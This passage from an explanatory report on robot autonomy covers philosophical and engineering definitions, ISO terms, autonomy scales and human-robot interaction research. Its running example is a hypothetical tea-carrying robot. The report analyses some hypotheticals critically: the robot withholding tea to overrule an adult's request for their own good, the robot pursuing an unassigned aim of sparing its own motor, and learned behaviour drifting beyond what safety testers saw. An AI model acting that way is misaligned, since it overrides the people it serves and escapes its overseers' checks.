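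One view, inspired by biology, is that a law or goal is a robot's own only if it serves the robot's survival. Steels (1995), in *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?*, relates intelligence to whether a system's behaviour contributes to its self-maintenance. Emmeche describes a similar criterion from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, for whom an autonomous system subordinates all changes to maintaining its own organisation. Many machines that researchers call autonomous agents would fail this test. The tea carrier would too, because it keeps the cup level for the family's sake and would continue to exist if it spilled all the tea.

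However, self-maintenance is fairly easy to imitate. In 1950 the physiologist W. Grey Walter described two mechanical tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, each with one light sensor, one touch sensor and two small radio tubes. With full batteries, a tortoise approached distant lights but turned away when they became too bright. As its batteries ran down, its sensitivity eventually fell, so the bright light in its "kennel" no longer repelled it, and it rolled in and recharged. A robot vacuum that returns to its dock does much the same. The tortoise returned without anyone directing it, but it did so because of the circuit Grey Walter had designed.

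Antonio Chella, another contributor to the collection by Duch and colleagues, asks for more than this. Chella argues that a really autonomous agent needs a body, and that its long interaction with the world should change its internal structure. One example is a starfish-shaped robot that builds a model of its own body by moving at random and updates the model after damage. Another is EcoBot, which refuels itself by converting insects into energy. A tea carrier with the starfish robot's ability might detect that its wrist had weakened and carry smaller cups. That ability would be useful, but the robot would still be bringing tea because somebody asked for it.

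### The case that present robots are not autonomous

Immanuel Kant held that a will is autonomous when it gives itself the law that it follows. That law has to come from reason, so people who act only on their appetites are heteronomous too, even if nobody gives them orders. Kant's standard is therefore higher than Castelfranchi's. A robot that developed a liking for tidy rooms would have a goal of its own, but to be autonomous in Kant's sense, it would also have to be able to judge whether it ought to pursue that goal.

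Present robots do not meet either standard. The tea carrier's goals come from its maker and the family who use it. Learning changes how the robot pursues those goals, but people still set them.

One objection is that people do not choose their basic drives either. Castelfranchi groups goals from evolution with goals from a designer, and Franklin and Graesser also treat them alike. If built-in goals ruled out autonomy, no human would be autonomous. A defender of the philosophical view can reply that people can examine the goals they inherited and reject some of them, as a hunger striker does. This is a good reply, but it makes autonomy depend on an ability that a machine might one day have. It supports the claim that present robots lack full autonomy but leaves open whether future robots could have it.

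Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, are more concerned with how the word affects our thinking. They separate a descriptive use of "autonomy", for what a machine does by itself, from the normative use in human life, which involves freedom and responsibility. Of the six forms of technical tool they distinguish, only the last is totally autonomous, and they regard it as science fiction. They worry that when we describe machines in human terms, we can slide from a statement of fact to a judgement about what ought to be. If the tea carrier scalds the child, it may be true that the robot was acting autonomously, in the sense that nobody was steering it, but saying so can easily sound like a reason to blame the robot instead of its maker.

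Gomila and Amengual (2012), in *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents*, similarly distinguish guaranteeing that a robot's behaviour stays within what is permissible from giving it the abilities it would need to take part in moral interaction. They speak of full-blown autonomy only in the second case. Protecting the child on the floor is a problem of the first kind, and solving it does not require the robot to be a moral agent.

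Engineers can accept all these arguments and keep using the word. *Agents Situated in Environments*, from another AI textbook, defines an autonomous agent as one that acts in the world without human intervention, which doesn't require the agent to have a self. Russell and Norvig likewise call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. They write that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent, but that this would hardly help anyone understand it. By the same reasoning, an engineer can call the tea carrier an agent because that helps to predict what it will do.

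Casanovas and Noriega (2025), in *Governance of artificial agency and AI value chains*, take a definition from defence and cybersecurity in which autonomy results from delegating a decision to an authorised entity within specific boundaries. This is even further from Kant's idea of autonomy, because a robot can have it only if somebody else gives it the authority.

The engineers' reply is sound as long as they only describe what the machine does. It does not justify a seller calling a robot autonomous and then suggesting that the family should trust it as they would a responsible adult.

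### When the robot decides that the tea should wait

If the tea carrier learns over several months in the house that the older person usually asks for tea at four o'clock, it gains autonomy by Russell and Norvig's standard, because more of its behaviour then depends on its own experience. Franklin and Graesser would count it as an autonomous agent from the start.

Suppose a service robot starts making the four o'clock tea before anyone has asked. Funk and Coeckelbergh discuss a similar case, in which a social robot records that its user often forgets the house key and starts memory games with the user without being told to. They call this "technical semi-autonomy" because the system sets some of its own aims while people monitor it. Castelfranchi would still ask whether the robot has its own motive for making the tea. If it is only predicting an order and carrying it out early, its autonomy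 is executive.

Suppose the older person asks for tea and the robot decides by itself that the tea should wait. Whether this is goal autonomy depends on the reason for the delay.

| Why the tea is late | Where the goal behind the delay comes from | What the robot chose |
|---|---|---|
| The child is lying in the way | The maker, who told the robot to touch nobody | The timing |
| The tea is too hot to serve | The maker, who set a temperature limit | The timing |
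| The person has slept badly after late tea | The maker, who told the robot to look after the person's sleep | A new intermediate goal (less tea in the afternoon) |
| The robot wants to spare its wrist motor, an aim nobody gave it | The robot | The final goal |

Castelfranchi treats the freedom to choose when to act as part of carrying out orders, so the first two rows involve only executive autonomy. Only the last row shows goal autonomy in the full sense, which no robot on sale has. In all four cases, the person in the armchair sees only that the tea is late, and so cannot tell the cases apart by watching.

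The third row deserves the most attention from makers, because a record of the person's habits and a broadly worded goal can be enough to make the robot act against what the person has just asked for.

### A robot that changes after the test

Learning can make the results of a safety test out of date. Suppose the robot whose maker guessed that the dog would be in the doorway on 10% of trips slows down whenever its estimate is 5% or more. Testers see it slow down at every doorway and approve it. It then goes to a home without a dog. After 11 clear trips its estimate is 1/21, just under 5%, so it starts to take the doorway at full speed. At five trips a day, this happens on the third day. The robot has no fault and delivers tea faster than before, but it will also take the doorway at full speed when a grandchild visits, which the testers never saw it do.

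Turning off the learning would prevent this, but then the robot would be more like the dung beetle. It would never discover that the rug in this house curls up at one corner, or that the child likes to move the cup.

The difficulty of the problem depends on what the robot can learn. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner report that research on self-adaptive software calls adaptation open if the system can take on new behaviours while it is running, and closed if it cannot. If the tea carrier can only switch between two doorway speeds, its adaptation is closed and testers can try both. If it uses a vision-language-action model that continues to train in the home, it may learn movements it did not have when testers saw it.

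Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner say that makers of systems that must be highly dependable need to analyse the design as well as test the system. They add that guarantees become more expensive as robots become more autonomous. One proposal they review sends every change through a single software manager, which either installs it completely or leaves the system as it was. For the tea carrier, such a manager could reject any learned change that raised the speed at a doorway. They also recommend automatic tests after every maintenance action. It would make sense to run these tests after every learned change too, since it alters the robot just as a technician's update would. Whether the law still regards the altered robot as the product the maker sold is a separate question.

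Goal autonomy raises the separate question of who may set the robot's goals and who may overrule them. Suppose the older person wants tea at five, but their daughter, who set up the robot, has asked it to limit tea after four, and the child wants it to chase the dog. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, argue that an explicit theory of delegation could help anyone adjusting an agent's autonomy to the situation. A home robot's maker would at least have to specify whose instructions count on which matters. For example, anyone in the room, including the child, might be allowed to tell the robot to keep away from them, while only adults could send it to fetch a hot drink.

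The robot's reason for refusing an order also matters. When it refuses to drive because the child is in the way, it is protecting someone else from an injury it would cause, but when it withholds tea to help the user sleep, it is overruling an adult on a matter that mainly concerns that adult. Funk and Coeckelbergh ask how autonomous robots can support human autonomy instead of replacing it. For the tea, the maker could have the robot mention the bad nights and then bring the tea anyway.

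## Robotics: autonomy as working without a human operator

When roboticists call a robot autonomous, they usually mean that nobody is operating it, and they grade robots by how much people still have to do. Most leave open who chose the robot's goal, such as making tea.

ISO's standard vocabulary defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". "Intended tasks" limits the claim to jobs the maker had in mind, so a robot that delivers tea by itself may still need help with other tasks. "Based on current state and sensing" excludes a machine that replays a timed list of movements, even if it reaches its destination.

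According to a note in the standard, engineers can evaluate the degree of autonomy for a particular application by the quality of the robot's decisions and by its independence from humans. A robot can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if the tea carrier drives through the child's game without calling anyone, it acts with complete independence but makes a bad decision. The standard sets no scale for service robots, and its only example of existing metrics is a technical report on medical electrical equipment.

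ISO's draft revision of December 2025 keeps the definition and adds an "autonomous mode", in which the robot accomplishes its assigned mission without direct human intervention. The draft's example is a service robot waiting for a command. A tea-carrying robot standing idle in the kitchen is therefore in autonomous mode, and would leave that mode if the older person's daughter started steering it from her phone.

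### Autonomy, automation and artificial intelligence

ISO's definition also fits the factory welding robot, which senses its own position, corrects its movements and works without an operator. Gammelli and colleagues would call that automation. They treat autonomy as the part of automation that involves active decision-making. Other automated machines make few decisions while they run. The designers of an autonomous robot assume less about its surroundings, so the robot has to understand them, reason about them and carry out courses of action that nobody prepared for it.

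A family could automate its tea delivery with a tray that runs along a ceiling rail from the kitchen to the armchair and stops when a sensor detects something in the way. The installers would have made nearly all the decisions when they put up the rail, whereas a wheeled robot has to decide on every trip how to get around obstacles such as a dog.

The same textbook defines artificial intelligence as the broad goal of building systems that perceive, reason, plan and solve problems in ways that parallel or exceed human abilities. AI supplies many of the tools for autonomy, but a robot can have one without the other. An operator in an office could make every decision for a robot that uses a learned model only to sharpen its camera picture. Another robot could find its own way around the living room with a search algorithm from the 1960s and no machine learning, which is what many people now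 mean by AI.

Hager, Rus and colleagues (2015), in the overview essay of the series *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, distinguish automation from autonomy by how engineers specify the system's behavior. In automation, engineers fix the rules in advance for every input they anticipate, so they can usually test the system against all of those inputs or a representative sample. The essay classes an airliner's autopilot as automation for this reason. An autonomous system has a goal and a set of laws that limit how it may reach the goal, because nobody can write a rule for every situation.

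The goal and the laws can conflict. Suppose the tea carrier has to reach the armchair while staying half a metre away from the child, and the child climbs into the older person's lap. Hager and colleagues want an autonomous system to detect the conflict and "fail" gracefully, which here could mean waiting at a distance with the cup level. If a designer had expected this case and written a rule for it, the robot's response would be automation. The boundary between automation and autonomy therefore depends partly on how much the designers foresaw, and two robots that behave identically can fall on different sides of it.

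In *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers argue that robots are a separate class from automation because they move about, handle objects and interact socially. They concede that the line between the two is blurred, and that robotics can learn from the much older research on how people work with automated machines. Most scales of robot autonomy derive from that research.

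### Three scales

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank studied how people and computers could share control of underwater machines, and listed ten ways of dividing the work. The most quoted version of the list is from a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. Suppose a dog is lying in the robot's path. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and a person works out the detour. At level 2 it lists all the possible detours, at level 3 it narrows the list to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it takes the recommended detour if the person approves, and at level 6 it takes it unless the person objects within a limited time. At level 7 it takes the detour and then reports what it did, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

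Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the robot tells the person about the detour. In a living room, the step from level 5 to level 7 matters more than these differences, because approval takes time. If the robot waits five seconds for an objection, a dog trotting at 2 metres per second can cover 10 metres, and the proposed detour may no longer make sense.

The 2000 paper also split automation into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. For example, the tea-carrying robot could interpret its camera images entirely by itself but still wait for approval before every detour.

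ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, came out of a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in the 2000s. It rates an unmanned system on three axes:

- **Mission complexity** rises if the tea carrier also has to boil the kettle and wash the cup.
- **Environmental difficulty** rises when the dog comes into the room or someone dims the lights.
- **Human independence** falls each time the robot has to call for help at the rug.

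These axes resemble the goals, uncertainties and interventions in Antsaklis's formulas. Scoring them separately avoids the problem those formulas had with the driverless airport train, because the train can score high on independence and low on environmental difficulty. Anyone who wants a single number still has to decide how to weight the axes.

Beer and colleagues developed their scale with service robots in mind. Its ten levels describe who does the sensing, planning and acting, which correspond to the stages of the see-think-act cycle. The table follows their 2014 version, with invented tea trips as examples.

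| Level | Tea trip | Sensing | Planning | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | The older person fetches the tea | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Teleoperation | An operator steers by camera and has the robot grip the cup | Both | Human | Both |
| 3. Assisted teleoperation | The same, but the robot swerves if the operator gets too close to the child | Both | Human | Both |
| 4. Batch processing | Someone draws the route on a tablet and the robot follows it | Both | Human | Robot |
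| 5. Decision support | The robot suggests two routes and a person picks one | Both | Both | Robot |
| 6. Shared control, human initiative | The robot does the job, and the daughter steps in if it has trouble | Both | Both | Robot |
| 7. Shared control, robot initiative | The robot does the job and asks for help if it gets stuck | Both | Both | Robot |
| 8. Executive control | Someone asks for tea and the robot works out the rest | Robot | Both | Robot |
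| 9. Supervisory control | The robot does everything while a person watches and can override it | Both | Robot | Robot |
| 10. Full autonomy | The robot brings tea at four o'clock, unasked and unwatched | Robot | Robot | Robot |

The trip described at the start of this report is at level 8. The robot does all the sensing and acting, and it shares the planning with the older person, who sets the goal while the robot finds the route. If a wheel catches on the rug and the robot asks for help, it drops to level 7. If the daughter then steers it free by phone, it drops to level 2 or 3.

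The order of the levels is less clear than their numbering makes it look. Levels 5, 6 and 7 have the same entries in all three columns and differ in who takes the initiative. From level 8 to level 9, the robot takes over the rest of the planning, but a person again shares the sensing. A family might reasonably consider a robot under constant watch less autonomous than one nobody is watching.

Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Autonomy*, a web page that introduces the subject through films and novels, grades initiative on a shorter scale of three kinds of permission. A robot may be allowed to perform a task unsupervised, to also change the constraints on how it performs the task, or to change the task itself. The tea carrier would need the first to carry the cup alone, the second to exceed its usual speed limit because the tea was getting cold, and the third to bring water instead. The page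 calls these computational autonomy and contrasts them with political autonomy, the "you're not the boss of me" sense familiar from science fiction. Nobody feared that the spinning-ball governor on a steam engine would rebel, although it regulated the engine without a human.

### How researchers use the word

In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) examined what researchers in human-robot interaction mean by autonomy. They searched two conferences and two journals for items with a word beginning "auton" in the title, abstract or keywords, up to the end of July 2023. They excluded 262 items in other formats, such as videos and extended abstracts, which left 500 full papers. Four researchers first annotated 40 of these, ten from each venue, until they agreed on the procedure. One of them then classified the other 460, consulting the rest about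 ambiguous cases.

Of the 500 papers, 98, or fewer than one in five, explicitly defined autonomy. Another 137 only implied a definition. In 238, "autonomous" was only a label, as in "autonomous robot". Sixteen used the term only when summarising earlier work, and 11 were about human autonomy.

Of the 235 papers that defined autonomy, 178 (76%) used the word in the operational sense, meaning how little a human operator is involved while the robot runs. Kim and colleagues assume that the papers with only a label also had this sense in mind, if they had any. That is plausible for a phrase like "autonomous vehicle", but the assumption raises the operational sense's share of the 500 papers from 36% to 83%.

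The remaining definitions took five other forms, and a paper could count under more than one. The researchers developed the categories while reading, so the counts show how well the papers fit this scheme but cannot show that six is the right number of forms.

| Form of autonomy | Papers | What it measures | The tea carrier has a lot of it if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 178 | How little a human operator is involved while the robot runs | nobody steers or corrects it |
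| Shared | 49 | How far operator and robot both work purposefully on the task | the daughter steers while the robot dodges the child |
| Cognitive | 34 | How far the robot reasons, decides and learns | it works out that a child may run back for a dropped toy |
| Non-deterministic | 18 | How much of the behaviour people leave unspecified before the robot starts | its instruction is "go to the armchair", with no list of moves |
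| Physical | 4 | How far the robot takes physical action | it can go anywhere in the house and recharge itself |
| Intentional | 3 | How far the robot itself works towards a goal that it represents internally | it finds a new way to the armchair when the dog blocks the old one |

Intentional autonomy requires much less than goal autonomy, although the two sound similar. The robot needs some internal record of its goal that guides its actions, and the goal may come from a person. A game-playing robot that picks its moves to win has a high degree of intentional autonomy, although Castelfranchi would call this executive autonomy.

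The name "non-deterministic" may mislead, because a route planner could compute the same path every time it met the same obstacles and still qualify. Kim and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to measure this form of autonomy. One could count the "if" statements in the code or the kinds of places the robot can cope with, but in either case the program would still determine what the robot does.

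In shared autonomy, the human and the robot can act at the same time (simultaneous control), as in the semi-autonomous mode of ISO's draft, or take turns (exchanged control). Someone who carries a robot vacuum from room to room and leaves it to clean each one is using exchanged control. Some researchers build requests for help into the robot's normal behaviour, so that asking an adult to straighten the rug would be one of its planned actions.

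### When neither the person nor the robot is in charge

Many scales treat human and robot involvement as adding up to a fixed total, so if the human does 90% of the work, the robot must do 10%. Kim and colleagues say that both ALFUS and the Beer scale do this at the extreme, where 100% human involvement leaves none for the robot. They propose measuring human and robot involvement separately, which gives four combinations.

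| | Robot works little towards a goal | Robot works hard towards a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator heavily involved** | An operator steers and the robot only copies the movements | An operator directs a group of robots, each finding its own way |
| **Operator hardly involved** | A robot wanders at random with a tray until somebody takes a cup | A robot brings the tea to the armchair |

Their example of the top right-hand case is a swarm of drones, which can keep an operator busy even though each drone does a lot for itself. They cite a robot that researchers built to wander without any sense of direction as an example of the bottom left-hand case. It has full operational autonomy because nobody operates it, but it has no intentional autonomy if it attaches no purpose to its wandering.

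The wandering tea tray would get the top mark on a scale that only counts the operator's work. For safety, though, it is the worst of the four places to put hot tea. Removing the operator does not by itself make the robot take over watching the child, so there may be neither a person nor a robot keeping the tea away from them.

The different senses of autonomy could also explain how experiments with conflicting results can both be right. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which people trusted a more autonomous robot more, and another in which they trusted it less. The first seems to have measured autonomy as freedom from human intervention, and the second as the robot's ability to think. A family might trust the tea carrier more once it stopped needing help at the rug, but less once it seemed to be forming its own judgments about them.

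This is still a hypothesis. The first study was about exercise robots and the second about people's reactions to a robot in a public place, so the setting or the participants could also explain the difference. Testing it properly would require one experiment that varies the two senses of autonomy separately. One group would meet a tea carrier with an operator, and another would meet one without. Within each group, half the people would meet a robot that follows simple rules, and half would meet a robot that reasons about what they want. If Kim and colleagues are right, trust should be higher without the operator and lower with the reasoning.

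What people believe about a robot can also affect whether they get hurt. In an experiment by Torre and colleagues, reviewed by Kim and colleagues, participants were less likely to swerve out of the way of a robot they took to be autonomous than of a teleoperated one. A visitor who sees "autonomous" on the tea carrier might therefore rely entirely on the robot to avoid a collision. In another study in the review, a more human-like appearance and a story about the robot, instead of a plain instruction manual, led people to rate it as more autonomous and more intelligent, although neither change would help it detect a child.

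### Arguments about levels

Levels are useful for telling people what they have to do. At level 2 of the car industry's scale, the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals, so the driver's safety can depend on knowing the level. A similar label on a home robot could show whether an adult has to stay in the room.

Designers and researchers also use levels of autonomy. Beer and colleagues want developers to ask what a robot should do, and to what extent, before they ask what it can do, and they offer ten levels to choose from. Experimenters in human-robot interaction vary operational autonomy more often than other forms, and they tend to take their levels from this scale, which makes their results easier to compare.

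Levels of autonomy are also useful to regulators, because a rule needs a threshold. A law could require a remote operator for every home robot below a certain level. The phrase "somewhat autonomous" would be too vague for such a law. However, a threshold gives manufacturers an incentive to design robots just to reach it.

The best-known criticism of levels of autonomy is in the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). A task force of the board reviewed many studies of these levels funded by the US Department of Defense and recommended that the department abandon the levels.

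One of its reasons is that a machine can be at several levels of autonomy at once. The tea carrier can keep the cup upright entirely by itself while it waits for the older person to point to a place on the table. The robot's level also changes during a job, as it did at the rug, so a single level can't accurately describe the robot or even one whole trip.

The task force also argued that levels draw attention to the computer and away from the people working with it. Sheridan's list was a vocabulary for describing how a human and a machine were interacting at a given moment. Others had turned it into a development plan, with each level as the next step. Programmes then built the functions each level required, and operators had to fill the gaps. According to the board, the results were brittle designs that needed extra staff and adapted poorly to new missions.

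The first argument is logically sound, and readers can check it against the tea trip. The second rests on what the task force saw in military programmes, which also fielded systems without enough training or support because of wartime urgency, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from thinking in levels.

The board wanted designers to assign each function explicitly to the human or the computer. The assignment could change between phases of a mission, and designers would have to state the trade-offs. For example, a plan that is optimal for expected conditions can work poorly in others. A robot that carries tea by the fastest route through the current furniture layout may do badly after the family moves the sofa.

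A defender of levels can reply that the board was criticising a misuse of them, and that the three columns in the Beer scale already do part of what it asked for. This reply holds when a level describes one function at one moment, but it doesn't justify giving a whole robot a single level. The car industry's scale partly avoids this problem because people roughly agree on what driving involves, whereas a home robot may carry tea, fold laundry and help somebody out of a chair, tasks that need different amounts of supervision.

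### Scales from 2025

More recently, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defined five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper is mainly about software agents, but the roles apply easily to robots. An older person who has to press "yes" before the robot crosses the room with a hot cup is an approver. The scale addresses part of the board's complaint because it describes the person's job directly. The paper also treats the level as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so a maker could build a very capable robot and still require approval for hot drinks.

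*Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, instead ranks robots by the work they can do. Its levels run from scripted motion through intelligent picking and placing, autonomous mobility and low-skill manipulation to tasks that depend on delicate control of force. A buyer can learn more about a robot's usefulness from these levels than from the older scales, but little about its supervision, since a robot that can handle a cup might do so with or without somebody watching.

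Neither scale has an axis for the robot's surroundings, although ALFUS had one two decades ago. The older person could be an approver on one scale, or the robot could reach the level for low-skill manipulation on the other, whether the robot is in an empty test kitchen or in a room with a child and a dog.

### Dividing the work between robot and person

If autonomy means working without an operator, making a robot safe involves deciding which parts of the work it should do and which a person should keep. Beer and colleagues warn that giving a machine the wrong functions, or relying on an unreliable machine, can make people less aware of what is going on and damage their trust. A robot can also create new work for its user while taking over existing tasks. A sensible division for the tea trip might look like this.

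| Function | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to have tea | Older person | It is their tea |
| Keeping the cup level | Robot | Corrections have to come within milliseconds |
| Staying clear of the child | Robot, and anyone in the room can stop it | A remote operator sees the child late and only through the cameras |
| Deciding whether a hot drink may cross the room while a toddler is loose | An adult at home | It depends on the child and on who is watching |
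| Getting free of the rug | Remote operator | It is rare and hard to plan for |

The allocation must account for both what a robot can do alone and what it is allowed to do alone. Bradshaw and colleagues treat these as separate dimensions of autonomy. The tea-carrying robot may be able to cross the room while a toddler is moving around, but still need an adult's permission.

The last row also depends on staffing. Suppose each robot needs its remote operator for one minute in ten, and the maker assigns ten robots to each operator. On average, the robots then need all of the operator's time. If they need help at random and independently of one another, then when one gets stuck, the chance that at least one of the other nine also needs help is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. With five robots per operator, it is 34%. A robot that is safe only when help comes at once is therefore unsafe under either arrangement,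 however well it drives. These figures don't measure how well operators help when they are free.

The maker could instead have the robot ask the older person to free the wheel. But many people who need a robot to bring their tea cannot safely bend down to a rug, and getting up to help could cause the fall that the robot was supposed to prevent. So the maker has to design for the case where nobody comes. The robot would have to stop, keep the cup level, warn people that the drink is hot, and be able to stay like that until the tea has cooled.

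## Autonomy and intelligence in present and future service robots

A tea carrier stuck on the rug seems to need some intelligence to wait safely when nobody comes to free it, because it has to recognise that it is stuck. However, in *An extended framework for characterizing social robots*, Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro (2019) reject the common assumption that the less help a robot needs, the more intelligent it must be. They point out that some fully autonomous machines, such as a traditional manufacturing machine, have very low intelligence.

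### Whether more autonomy requires more intelligence

Baraka and colleagues define a social robot's autonomy as the extent to which it can do its tasks without outside intervention. They write "intervention" rather than "interaction" because a robot that talks with people all day may not need their help. They define intelligence as the ability to work out the behaviour most likely to achieve a goal when conditions are changing and uncertain. A machine that presses caps onto bottles is highly autonomous because it can run for weeks without help, but it needs almost no intelligence because every bottle arrives in the same place.

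For any given task, though, a robot's intelligence limits how autonomous it can be, and its maker can choose any level of autonomy up to that limit. If the tea carrier can't tell a sleeping dog from a rumpled rug, someone will have to step in whenever the dog lies down, even if the maker wants it to work without an operator.

Better software is only one way to reduce the help a robot needs. The family can tape down the rug, or the maker can fit larger wheels that roll over its curled edge. Antsaklis would call the robot with larger wheels more autonomous because it reaches the same goals under more uncertainties, but it is no better at working out what to do.

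Intelligence in Baraka and colleagues' sense and autonomy in the control engineer's sense both concern reaching goals despite uncertainty, so they would be hard to tell apart without cases like the larger wheels. Antsaklis counts the result, whether it comes from a clever plan or a big wheel. The bottling machine ranks low on Antsaklis's scale because it faces so little uncertainty, and high on a roboticist's because nobody operates it. The research group Epoch AI would exclude it from its assessment of autonomous robots, which covers only systems that perceive their surroundings, make decisions and act without human control. That also excludes most industrial robots in use.

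*Cognition-Autonomy Framework* (Vernon and Vincze, 2017), a report for a European robotics project, gives these two senses separate names. The *degree* of autonomy is how much of the work the robot does without human help. The *strength* of autonomy is how much unpredictability it can handle in its task and surroundings. The bottling machine's autonomy is high in degree but weak. A hospital robot that could find its way through any crowded corridor, but had to ask a nurse before every move, would have strong autonomy but a low degree of it.

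Vernon and Vincze add that robots can be useful without a very high degree of autonomy, which may not even be desirable. Asking for help well is difficult because the robot has to recognise that it needs help, ask at the right time, allow time for a person to assess the situation, and learn from the help it gets.

Suppose one tea carrier drives onto the rug and calls an operator when its wheel jams. Another detects the curled edge from three metres away and calls at once. At half a metre per second, the second robot gives the operator six seconds to look at the room before it reaches the edge. It is more intelligent than the first, but it will probably make more calls, because it will also ask about some rugs that it could have crossed. Anyone who only counted calls would therefore rank it as less autonomous.

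### The European roadmap's levels

The *Robotics 2020 Multi-Annual Roadmap* (2015), a guide to priorities for European Union research funding, also rates autonomy and intelligence separately. It grades "decisional autonomy", a robot's ability to act autonomously, from 0 to 11. The names in the table come from the roadmap, and the tea trips are invented examples.

| Level | Name | What the tea carrier does |
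|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing (the roadmap says every robot has some autonomy and keeps this level only to match its other scales) |
| 1 | Basic action | Replays a fixed lifting sequence, moving on when each joint reaches its position |
| 2 | Basic decisional autonomy | Picks "go" or "wait" when a sensor detects something ahead |
| 3 | Continuous basic decisional autonomy | Slows down steadily as the dog gets closer |
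| 4 | Simple autonomy without environment model | Steers around whatever is in front of it at each moment |
| 5 | Simple autonomy with environment model | Does the same, but keeps track of the child behind the sofa |
| 6 | Task autonomy | Puts the steps in order, and goes back for the cup if it is still in the kitchen |
| 7 | Constrained task autonomy | Carries half-full cups because its wrist motor is weak |
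| 8 | Multiple task autonomy | Chooses between making tea and folding laundry |
| 9 | Dynamic autonomy | Changes its route while the dog is still getting up |
| 10 | Mission-oriented autonomy | Abandons the laundry when somebody spills the tea |
| 11 | Distributed autonomy | Weighs requests from the family against its own priorities and makes requests itself |

The roadmap's example of level 6 is a robot that cleans a room using a map it has made, returns to areas it missed and recharges when its battery runs low. A good robot vacuum does this, so an ordinary household appliance ranks above the middle of the scale. In the previous year's edition, euRobotics' *Robotics 2020 Multi-Annual Roadmap* (2014), the same cleaning robot was at level 5. The later edition split simple autonomy into two levels, one with a model of the surroundings and one without, which moved every higher level up by one.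 A buyer comparing two robots' levels would need to know which edition each came from.

The levels are not ordered by their importance for safety. At level 9, the robot can revise its decisions fast enough to keep up with events around it. A robot that works near a child needs that ability even if its only job is carrying tea, yet the scale places that ability above the ability to choose between several jobs.

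The roadmap divides cognitive ability into components such as interpreting, predicting and reasoning, and warns that a single rating for all of them would probably mislead. A robot vacuum's ratings, for example, differ widely. The 2014 edition puts it at level 5 of 10 for decisional autonomy, while its checking for missed areas corresponds to level 3 of 8 for predicting the effects of actions and events. The same edition uses domestic vacuums to illustrate level 1 of 7 for cognitive interaction with people, because they have only a few buttons and display little information. The tea carrier would need level 7 on the prediction scale, which is the ability to assess what an event, such as a child starting to crawl towards the cup, implies for the safety of the robot's users.

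Any level of autonomy is harder to reach when the surroundings are cluttered or changing, mistakes have serious consequences, the robot must work for long periods without help, or it must make a wide range of decisions. If a robot carries hot tea instead of folded towels, the main difference is that mistakes can do more harm. The robot must therefore be much more certain of what its cameras show before it acts, so it might manage level 6 with towels but not with tea.

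The roadmap has a separate scale for dependability. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner list its levels, which start at 0 (no dependability) and include 2 (failing safe), 4 (graceful degradation) and 7 (predictive dependability). A robot could be at level 10 for autonomy but level 1 for dependability. A robot at level 4 on both scales would be a better choice for carrying tea past a child.

### Four robots compared

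The table gives ratings for four typical machines on each of the three senses of autonomy and on intelligence as Baraka and colleagues define it. The ratings are rough judgements, and individual models will differ.

| Robot | Autonomy under uncertainty | Autonomy as learning | Operational autonomy | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Medium: it handles most floors, but has only one simple job | Low: it learns the floor plan and little else | High: it runs unattended until it gets stuck | Low |
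| Hospital delivery robot | Medium: it copes with people in corridors, on routes that staff keep clear | Low: it relies on a map and rules from its installers | High on its routes, although staff load it and sometimes free it | Low to medium: it plans routes and detours |
| Teleoperated humanoid | Low alone, high together with its operator | Low, although recordings of its work can train later models | Very low | Low: the operator makes the decisions |
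| Home humanoid with a learned model | Low to medium: it can attempt jobs in many homes, but often fails | Medium: it learned its movements from data, but may not learn after delivery | High in a test, lower in a product that comes with remote help | Medium, and the highest of the four |

The vacuum ranks above the home humanoid in one column and below it in another. The vacuum needs less help because its job is simple and a mistake only leaves some dust behind. The humanoid is better at working out what to do with an unfamiliar object, but its tasks are much more demanding. A column for goal autonomy would have "none" in every row, because people chose all four robots' goals.

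The teleoperated humanoid is the easiest robot to misjudge. A visitor who watches it fold a shirt may not realise that the skill and good judgement belong to a remote operator, and might expect the robot to show the same judgement around a child when no one is controlling it. Baraka and colleagues warn that a robot's perceived intelligence can differ drastically from its actual intelligence, and that designers need to keep this gap small so that people trust the robot appropriately.

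Rating the learned model for autonomy is harder, because Russell and Norvig compare an agent's own percepts with its designer's knowledge, and the model's training data may be neither. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian humanoid maker Figure, describes a learned controller that replaced 109,504 lines of engineers' code and was trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and in simulation. The robot therefore depends less on its designers' rules, but most of what replaced them was learned from other people's movements before this robot had sensed anything. If the model stays fixed after delivery, it will not learn the details of a particular home, such as a rug that curls up at the corner.

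### A test in thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested a newer model, Helix 2.5, in homes where the company had collected no data. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing tasks there "without any new training".

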